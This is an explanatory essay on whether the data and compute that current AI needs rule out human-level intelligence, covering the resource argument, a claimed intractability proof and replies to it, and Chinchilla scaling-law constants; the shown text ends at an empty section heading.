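# Do the data and compute that current AI needs count against reaching human-level intelligence?

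## What is the argument from data and compute, and what would it show?

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The largest language model in the DeepSeek-V4 series, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word, so the model was trained on roughly 250,000 times as much language as the child encounters. The model is not an extreme case, since DeepSeek places it three to six months behind the best systems on reasoning tests.

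Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers take this difference as a sign that current AI is taking the wrong approach. The resource argument is a specific version of this worry. According to this argument, current methods need more data and compute (computing power) to represent complex concepts than anyone can get, so they will not reach human-level intelligence. Human-level intelligence here means the ability to do, and to learn to do, the range of intellectual work that people can.

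### How a network learns

These systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data, hidden layers transform it, and an output layer produces a response, such as a label for an image or a probability for each possible next word. Each connection between units has an adjustable number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token.

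Training sets the parameters. A language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The token that actually comes next is the right answer, and a number called the loss measures the error. The usual loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If that probability was 2 per cent, the loss is about 3.9; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7, and at 100 per cent it is zero. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and the training program changes all the parameters slightly in those directions. The process repeats with the next stretch of text. The average loss falls over trillions of tokens, but each change is small, which is partly why a network usually has to be trained on something many times before it handles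 it well.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Processing each token takes arithmetic with every active parameter, so training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute.

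In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually comes later, and for language models it mostly uses tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek reports that after pretraining it trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did.

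A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance. For a language model, this depends a good deal on whether one counts its training data. A trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples or an instruction in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Taken alone, this in-context learning looks very sample-efficient. But it appears to emerge only after training on very large amounts of data, as Frank (2023) points out, and people do the same thing with far less.

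Inductive bias also matters for the comparison with people. It is whatever makes a learner prefer some rules over others, and a learner needs it because many different rules fit any finite set of examples. Part of it can come from the architecture, the fixed structure of the network as distinct from its training objective, learning rule, data and size. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gives the example of convolution, a design common in image recognition, which makes a network treat a circle in the top left of a picture as the same shape as a circle in the bottom right. The network then does not have to learn the equivalence from examples at every position. A learner whose bias suits the task therefore needs fewer examples than one whose bias does not.

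### What counts as representing a concept

If a network forms concepts, it does so as a by-product of lowering the loss, without anyone writing them in by hand. In networks trained on images, for instance, some internal units come to respond to horizontal lines and others to more complex parts of a picture. By an undemanding standard, a network represents a concept when something inside it responds to instances of that concept and helps produce the right output.

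Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that to have a concept is to have a model of the class that one can use for tasks one was not trained on. Their example is handwriting. The best networks of the time made errors on only 0.2 per cent of test images of handwritten digits, close to human accuracy, after training on the standard collection's 6,000 images of each digit. A person who sees a single example of an unfamiliar character can not only recognise the next one but also draw new versions of it, break it into strokes, and invent further characters that would belong to the same alphabet.

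A single system can meet one standard and fail the other. Marcus discusses a DeepMind network that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A widely shared video credited the network with realising that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at Vicarious then tested a more efficient successor, which failed on slightly altered versions of the game, such as one with the paddle at a different height or one with an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concludes that such systems have no concept of a wall, only responses that work in a narrow set of situations. That seems right about those game-playing systems, but it does not follow for networks with far broader training. The case shows that anyone who claims a concept requires a certain amount of data must also say how wide a range of situations the concept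 has to cover.

### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the resource argument runs as follows.

1. Human-level intelligence requires a system to represent a great many complex concepts.
2. Current methods need some amount of data and compute to represent them. Call this amount R.
3. R is more than anyone can obtain.
4. Therefore current methods will not reach human-level intelligence.

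The fourth line follows from the first three, but each of those three contains a phrase that people interpret in different ways.

"Human-level intelligence" can mean different things. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines it by performance: machines reach human level when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and OpenAI before founding Safe Superintelligence, has described a different goal. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience on the job. His model of success is something like a brilliant 15-year-old who does not know much yet but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.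 Developers could in principle meet the performance definition by paying in advance for the examples needed to teach every concept. A system that needs an enormous number of examples for each new skill would still fall short of Sutskever's goal, however much money its developers had.

AI Impacts takes "current methods" to cover techniques that people already know and that involve no qualitatively new ideas. This definition is sensible but imprecise, because methods change all the time without anyone announcing a new idea, and R changes with them. According to a 2024 estimate, which the website If Anyone Builds It quotes in *But won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an eightfold cut every two years. The estimate concerns compute and not data, but it means that premise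 2 needs to specify a date.

Premise 3 also assumes that data can be used up, which is true of only some data. Developers can use compute to make more through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checking program picks out the successes, and the model trains on those. Patel makes this point in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and adds that the model must already have some chance of finding a right answer, because otherwise there are no successes to train on.

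Even if all three premises hold, line 4 is only about current methods. To conclude that human-level AI is infeasible, the argument needs two more lines.

5. Nobody will find a method that needs much less.
6. Therefore human-level AI is infeasible.

Line 5 is a forecast about research, and nothing in lines 1 to 4 supports it. The writers who started the argument do not assert it either. Marcus holds that deep learning (training networks with many layers) needs other techniques alongside it to reach artificial general intelligence. Lake and colleagues expect future networks to look very different from those of 2016 and to learn from much less data. They were all telling the field to change its methods, which suggests they thought some method could work.

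### Three versions

People who cite the resource argument often have quite different claims in mind.

On the impossibility version, R grows so fast with the complexity of what a system has to learn that no physically possible computer could supply it. Some cognitive scientists claim to have proved this. This version is stronger than the others because, if it covers every method engineers could use to get a human-like system from data, it also rules out the better method, and line 5 needs no separate defence.

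In the affordability version, R is finite but too large for the available text, chips, electricity or money. AI Impacts' wording fits this version: training a system to human level "will require more data than we will be able to generate or acquire". Because this claim is about quantities, it can be true in one year and false ten years later, and the right way to test it is to estimate supply and demand.

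On the missing-idea version, the size of R matters mainly as evidence that people, who learn the same things from far less, are doing something that machines are not. Adding resources, on this version, will not supply it. Sutskever leans this way. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary of the interview, he predicted that scaling up models by another factor of 100 would make a difference without transforming what they can do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page from Wellesley College, says more flatly that the technical approach behind large language models is incompatible with learning a language from only millions of tokens. On this view, any system that manages it will either start from a model already trained on more tokens or use other AI techniques.

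These versions depend on different evidence. If developers could afford a hundred times more compute, the affordability version would be much weaker, but the missing-idea version might be unaffected. A developer who lacked the idea could still build a machine that does most human work by paying for all the data and compute that current methods need.

### Where the argument came from

The missing-idea version is the oldest of the three in the recent literature. Lake and colleagues built it around Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network trained on 200 million frames of the game, about 924 hours of play, but scored less than 10 per cent of what DeepMind's professional player did after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83 and 96 per cent, but one of them was below 3.5 per cent after two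 hours of play (random button-pressing gets about 1.5 per cent) and had reached only 46 per cent after 231 hours. Two of the researchers scored about as well as the professional or better after watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practising for at most 20 minutes.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player brings years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines must not either if they are to learn like people. They proposed that a learner needs early "start-up software", such as the expectation that objects persist and that other agents have goals, as well as the ability to build causal models and reuse parts of old knowledge in new combinations.

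Their answer is good, but if prior knowledge explains most of the human's speed, then two hours understates how much experience the human needed. Part of the remedy might then be to give the machine prior experience too. Pretraining does roughly that, using large amounts of data and compute. We can't tell from the Frostbite networks whether it supplies the right kind of experience, because each was trained from scratch on one game.

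Marcus turned the complaint into a general criticism of deep learning. The first of his ten concerns is that the technique is "data hungry", which he illustrates with the invented word *schmister*, defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, with no training examples. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. This is no longer true of language models, which can use a word defined in the prompt through in-context learning. His concern about the amount of data required has held up better, because the models acquire this ability only by training on a vast amount of text.

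Marcus also explains why the need for so much data and compute matters. With infinite data and computing resources "there might be little need for any other technique", but data is finite, and a network that has seen only part of the possibilities must generalise to the rest. He cites a worry of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that image networks can cope with objects seen from new viewpoints only by copying their feature detectors across an exponentially growing grid or by training on a set of labelled images that grows in the same way. The argument still has this form, in which the data and compute needed grow much faster than the resulting ability.

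Marcus suspected in 2018 that deep learning was approaching a wall, but developers kept scaling it up with more data and compute. The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million images; DeepSeek's model has about 27,000 times as many parameters. The forecast of a wall has held up badly, while the claim that deep learning needs a lot of data has held up well, which is one reason to judge them separately.

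A year later, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) built the argument into a definition of intelligence. It proposes that a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. For example, a lookup table could match each new situation to the most similar one on file and return the stored response. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well without understanding anything. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

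This sharpens the first premise, possibly too much. If intelligence just is efficient learning, then an inefficient learner cannot be very intelligent whatever it achieves, and the resource argument succeeds by definition, regardless of the facts about supply. Chollet offers the definition only as a useful guide for research and denies that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical objection that Chollet measures efficiency with a set of abstract visual puzzles, and a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead.

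AI Impacts introduced the supply premise in its list of eleven published arguments against current methods reaching human level. It labels one argument "Data hunger" and credits Marcus, but Marcus had written that deep learning does poorly where data are scarce. AI Impacts itself formulated the claim that the data for human-level AI will be out of reach. The group presents this as an argument worth listing and takes no position on its strength. The affordability version therefore depends on a premise that was introduced without an estimate to support it.

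### The brain as an existence proof

The usual reply is based on humans. If Anyone Builds It notes that humans learn from little data and that the whole body runs on about 100 watts, the power of a large light bulb. So no law of nature prevents a physical system from achieving general intelligence with little data and power. Sutskever drew the same conclusion from the way people learn, which he called "a proof that it can be done".

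*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) identifies a gap in the simple form of the reply. No single brain can do every job, although a population of brains can together do any human task, each at the price of one worker. If each brain has room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every job might need far more storage than a brain and cost far more to run. This problem doesn't arise for a target like Sutskever's 15-year-old, because one brain is enough to show that such a learner can exist.

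There is a second gap, between what can exist and what people can build. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of its water over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Something possible can be infeasible because nobody can turn its description into a specification, or because the specification is too delicate to carry out. AI Impacts thinks neither obstacle applies to intelligence, so the fact that human-level intelligence is possible strongly suggests that people can build it. This is convincing about delicacy, since an engineer does not need to copy a particular brain molecule by molecule and many designs might work. It is less convincing about specification, because "whatever the brain does when it learns" identifies a process without specifying how it works, and according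 to the missing-idea version of the argument, the field lacks a usable description of that process.

Sutskever also cautions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching the brain could take more hardware than its power consumption suggests. He adds that evolution may have supplied much of what people appear to learn quickly, especially in vision and movement. He doubts that it explains how people learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and he infers that people have some better general principle of learning. He has opinions about what the principle is but declined to discuss them, so others cannot check the inference.

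The reply is strong against line 5 if line 5 means that no better method exists. It is much weaker against the impossibility version, because someone can accept that evolution produced an efficient learner and still deny that engineers could arrive at one from data. The reply doesn't challenge lines 1 to 4. It even depends on present systems being wasteful, since otherwise they wouldn't contrast with people.

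The existence of brains also doesn't show when AI will reach human level. *If Anyone Builds It* expects a shortage of data to slow the companies only until they invent more efficient methods, and cites the money and talent now going into the search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom AI Impacts quotes, suspects that human-level AI will take hundreds of years, based on how long other hard problems have taken. Physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and for more than 60 years people have been expecting controlled fusion to be 40 years away. Brooks's guess dates from 2018 and now looks very long, but the existence of brains is no evidence against it, because brains would exist whether human-level AI took decades or centuries.

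## Has it been proved that human-level cognition cannot be learned from data?

The argument that resource needs make human-level AI impossible rests mainly on one theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They don't limit this claim to today's methods. Computable, a Dutch IT trade magazine, told its readers that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning.

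The theorem is about learning in general, and whether it also covers learning from human behaviour is the main point of dispute.

### What makes a problem intractable

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions of every size. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Trying every combination always works, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ of them. For 100 variables that is about 10³⁰, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that tests a billion billion combinations a second. Adding ten more variables would make it take about a thousand times longer. Researchers call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, which is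 a million when n is 100.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Satisfiability has answers that are quick to check, because anyone can plug the proposed values into the formula and see whether it comes out true. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, although nobody has proved it. As *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts, researchers came to accept NP-hardness as sufficient reason to regard a problem as intractable. But this judgement is about the general case, and a method that is too slow to be useful on some formulas may still be fast on all the formulas anyone needs to solve.

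### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw examples, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and s has length n. The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair occurs. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way.

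"Roughly" is very generous here. Suppose B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks at random gives a human-like response with probability |B_s|/|B|, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) has to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d when n is large. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1 per cent. With situations 1,000 bits long and a margin of 1/n, a program that scored 1.1 per cent would pass. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with some non-negligible probability δ(n).

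Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors, the sampling is unbiased, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist, because the authors grant that human thinking is a form of computation and that a human-level program is therefore possible in principle. They claim that nobody can find one from data in a realistic amount of time, and they argue that if the task is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

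### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve another problem quickly, and that other problem is already known to be intractable. They call it Perfect-vs-Chance, and they say themselves that it has no special connection to human cognition. The solver can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

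- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k predicts y better than a coin toss, except by a margin of at most 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The margin in the second case is tiny. If n is 10,000 and c is one half, it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different. If a solver has tried a billion programs and none works, the perfect one may be among those still untried, and the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length.

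The reduction then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and give M the samples. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50 per cent.
3. Run M many times, because each run may fail. If a run succeeds 1 time in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000.
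4. Test every program that M produces on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If it clearly beats 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, then a program that meets Ingenia's standard exists, and M will almost certainly find one in at least one of its runs. If no program of that size does better than chance, M can't produce one that does. We can distinguish the two cases by testing M's programs on fresh samples. A million samples, for example, are more than enough to tell a program that is right 51 per cent of the time from one that is right 50 per cent. Each step takes polynomial time, so M would give a fast solution, with a small chance of error, to an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, M can't exist either.

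This is mainly a result about compute. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would consume astronomical amounts of time and samples, but the reduction only rules out fast methods, and a slow one could work with a modest amount of data. Suppose a perfect program of at most K bits exists. Ingenia could test every program up to that length and keep one that fits all the samples. A program that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of fitting m random samples. There are roughly 2ᴷ programs, so about 69 samples per bit, plus a few hundred more for safety, are enough to rule out all the bad ones. For a program of a million bits, that is around 70 million samples. Testing 2 to the power of a million programs would be impossible, but the theorem does not show that the world contains too little text.

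It also doesn't give a value for R, the amount of data and compute that the resource argument says is needed. NP-hardness describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and it doesn't give the amount required at any particular size.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind, such as language or perception. They reason that engineers can only use procedures that finish in a reasonable time, and the theorem shows that these procedures fail, so whatever engineers have built must have failed too. They call even impressive-looking systems "decoys" and argue that a system seems human-like only because people haven't tested it rigorously enough, citing studies in which the likeness broke down under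 harder tests.

They also reject the idea of building a mind one capacity at a time. If engineers could build the pieces quickly and combine them quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

Even leaving aside the question of human data, the theorem does not carry over directly to existing systems. An NP-hardness result means that every fast method fails on some cases, not that a given method failed on the case its builders cared about. The paper also states that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", which sounds worse than it is. There are 2ⁿ possible situations of length n, so a system wrong in one situation in a million would still be wrong in exponentially many.

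Their claim that existing systems miss Ingenia's standard is hard to believe. Suppose the situation is a passage of human-written text and the behaviour is the next token. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so random guessing would almost never be right, and models do far better than that on text they haven't seen. Text is only one part of human behaviour, but Ingenia's standard is an average over situations, so a program that did well on a common kind of situation and guessed on the rest would pass. The harder tests they cite may well show that models differ from people in important ways, but that is a much weaker finding than a failure to beat chance.

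### Human behaviour is one distribution

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is the main reply. Guerzhoy points out that the letter D stands for two different things in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time.

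The switch happens in step 2 of the reduction, where M receives samples from an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. If M is only a method for learning human behaviour, there is no reason to expect it to work on those samples, and its failure there would prove nothing about people. The original paper's appendix avoids this by requiring M to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work under that definition. But then AI-by-Learning is the wrong name, because the task is to learn any tractable function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this can't be done in general.

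Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. If the situations are chess positions, people's moves follow the rules of chess, and if they are photographs, they have the layered structure of natural scenes. The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy says van Rooij has implied that this restriction matters. However, it excludes very little. It still allows, for example, distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no one would produce.

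He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. If every clause in the formula contains only two variables, it can be solved quickly, and one has to look at the formula to know whether that is the case. Similarly, one would have to look at human behaviour to find out whether it is hard to learn.

Once D is fixed and some program of allowed length captures it, there is always a fast method that solves the task by ignoring the data and printing that program. This is useless to an engineer who doesn't know which program to print, but it means that a single distribution can't be intractable in the theorem's sense. Intractability is a property of a large family of distributions that one method has to handle. Ingenia's guarantee that a suitable program exists therefore makes the paper's interpretation of its theorem harder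 to defend.

One of Guerzhoy's objections is that the proof would also rule out a task machines have already learned. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout would not change the mathematics. Yet the network that set off the 2012 boom was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and learned to classify them well. So either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by learning a task, the proof has a flaw, or someone has accomplished an intractable task.

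Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that classifying photographs is much less than human perception, and Guerzhoy agrees that image recognition in general remains unsolved. His second example is harder to answer, because the same substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that is trivial to learn. The reductio shows that a proof that human cognition can't be learned has to use some fact about human cognition, and that their proof doesn't use any. It doesn't show that human cognition is learnable.

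The claim to have found a lower bound fails for the same reason. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring the method to cope with every distribution makes the task harder. The proof does not show that the easier conditions outweigh this requirement. Guerzhoy lists his reply as a 2026 paper in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

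### Learners that suit their problem

The no-free-lunch theorems are a related result about learning: averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. Suppose a machine has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, guessing 0 is right half the time, and so is guessing 1. The pattern helps only in a world where patterns tend to continue. A learner that does better on one kind of problem does worse on others, but this doesn't matter if the others never come up.

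Guerzhoy notes that for any particular computable function, some model suits it, as convolutional networks seem to suit photographs. A learner whose inductive bias fitted human behaviour might therefore succeed even if a blind search through all programs would take far too long. Nobody has built a human-level system, so nobody can identify the right bias. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find it, but adds that finding it has not been shown to be mathematically impossible.

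Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the theorem more carefully than the paper's abstract does. According to the report, the theorem shows that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers narrow that class whenever they choose an architecture. But the restrictions also have to fit the data, which the qualifier doesn't mention. The theorem fully supports the statement that no fast method can learn every distribution that some short program captures.

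That limit applies to learning arbitrary functions, and it rules out a universal learning machine, but it does not prove that human-level cognition cannot be learned from data.

### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that human-level AI is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved such AI is inevitable. He thinks someone could in principle try to repair the theorem's proof by reducing a known hard problem to the task of learning from genuine human behaviour, though the attempt would fail if that task turned out not to be NP-hard.

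Anyone attempting this would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. The definition would also have to describe a family of distributions, for the reason given above, and every distribution in the family would have to be recognisably human.

The most promising candidate starts from the fact that people can follow instructions. If a person can carry out any algorithm, then human behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of every algorithm, and some algorithms are very hard to learn from examples. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. A learner that saw only the inputs and outputs of such functions might never do better than chance.

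Guerzhoy doubts that this works. People have little working memory, so they usually need pen and paper to run a long algorithm. If the data include what they write down, the learner sees every intermediate step, which may make the problem much easier. Leaving those steps out may make the problem artificial. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, because the key is missing from the data, and another person couldn't predict them either. It also isn't clear that people run arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly run known ones or close variants, and a learner whose data included the code for those wouldn't have to work them out from inputs and outputs. A successful repair would require finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn and matters for human-level intelligence.

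### What evolution and children show

The theorem also depends on the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that this assumption may beg the question. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either the assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened. He would sooner doubt the assumption, but it seems simpler to doubt that producing such creatures is intractable.

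This argument works better against van Rooij and colleagues' headline claim, that *creating* systems with human-level cognition is intractable, than against their theorem. The theorem is about Ingenia's task, which requires matching a given sample of human behaviour. Evolution did not have to match any such sample, and whatever it produced would have counted.

Children's situation is closer to Ingenia's. They observe samples of what people around them say and do, and within a few years they behave in human ways far more often than chance would allow. Their evolved brains presumably give them a helpful inductive bias, but the theorem covers any learning method, including one with that bias. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, children could not learn that behaviour in a reasonable time either. Engineers still have to find a similar bias, and Guerzhoy's reply does not show how hard that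 will be.

### An argument that is not about cost

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar-sounding conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), but they argue that the human mind depends on a complex system that no one can model mathematically well enough to reproduce on a computer. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is computation and argue that finding the right program would take too much computation, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that an adequate program exists. Guerzhoy separates arguments about the resources needed for learning from arguments that a computer could not do the task at all, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument is of the second kind. If they are right, unlimited data and compute would make no difference.

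## What do scaling laws say that improvement costs?

Scaling laws come closer than the theorem about learning to quantifying R, the data and compute that current methods need, because researchers derive them from experiments on the kind of network that companies build. In the resource argument, pessimists cite scaling laws because each improvement takes so much data and compute, and optimists cite them because the improvement is so predictable.

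### How researchers fit a scaling law

A team trains many models with different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, then looks for one formula that closely predicts each model's final loss from N and D. If the formula fits well, the team can predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law in N, in D and in training compute, as long as the other resources are plentiful. Under a power law, each doubling of a resource cuts the loss by the same percentage. For parameters, the cut was about 5 per cent. Some of these trends held as the resource grew more than ten-million-fold. They saw no flattening at the upper end, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

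"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised developers to use extra compute mostly to make models larger. For ten times the compute, it recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Models from the next two years fit this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly parameter updates shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. Stopping a run partway through a long schedule gives a higher loss than using a schedule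 that ends at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which balances parameters and data to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute.

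Developers often depart from this ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model on far more text than the rule recommends makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek's largest model was trained on about 670 tokens for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses at a time. Part of the reason current models are trained on so much text is therefore to reduce running costs, and developers could reach the same loss with less text and a larger model.

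### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β control how fast these terms shrink, and A and B set their starting sizes.

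E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a perfect predictor could give the correct probability of each name after "Her name was", but it couldn't determine which one the writer chose. The rest of the loss, the size term plus the data term, is called the reducible loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and refitted the formula. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the original paper's other two methods supported that figure. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

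There were two causes. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed. The printed paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

To halve the size term, N^α has to double, so N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α), or about 8 with the published α of 0.34. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much D with the published β of 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both terms takes about 90 times the compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 49 times.

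| | Hoffmann and colleagues (published) | Besiroglu and colleagues (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Parameters needed to halve the size term | 7.7 times | 7.3 times |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 11.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Compute needed to halve both | 91 times | 49 times |

Nearly all the difference comes from β. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02. Raising or lowering both by that much gives a figure between 40 and 60 times the compute.

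Errors in the exponents matter more the further one extrapolates, because each new halving of the reducible loss multiplies the required compute again. Cutting the reducible loss to an eighth takes about 760,000 times the compute with the published constants and about 116,000 times with the corrected ones. A small error in the second decimal place of an exponent can therefore make an estimate of the compute needed for a distant goal wrong by a large factor.

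For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is E and about 0.08 comes from each of the other two terms. Using 49 times the compute would lower the loss to 1.90, a fall of only 4 per cent. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (a geometric mean) would rise from 13.9 to 15.0 per cent. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2 per cent.

### Ord's pessimistic reading

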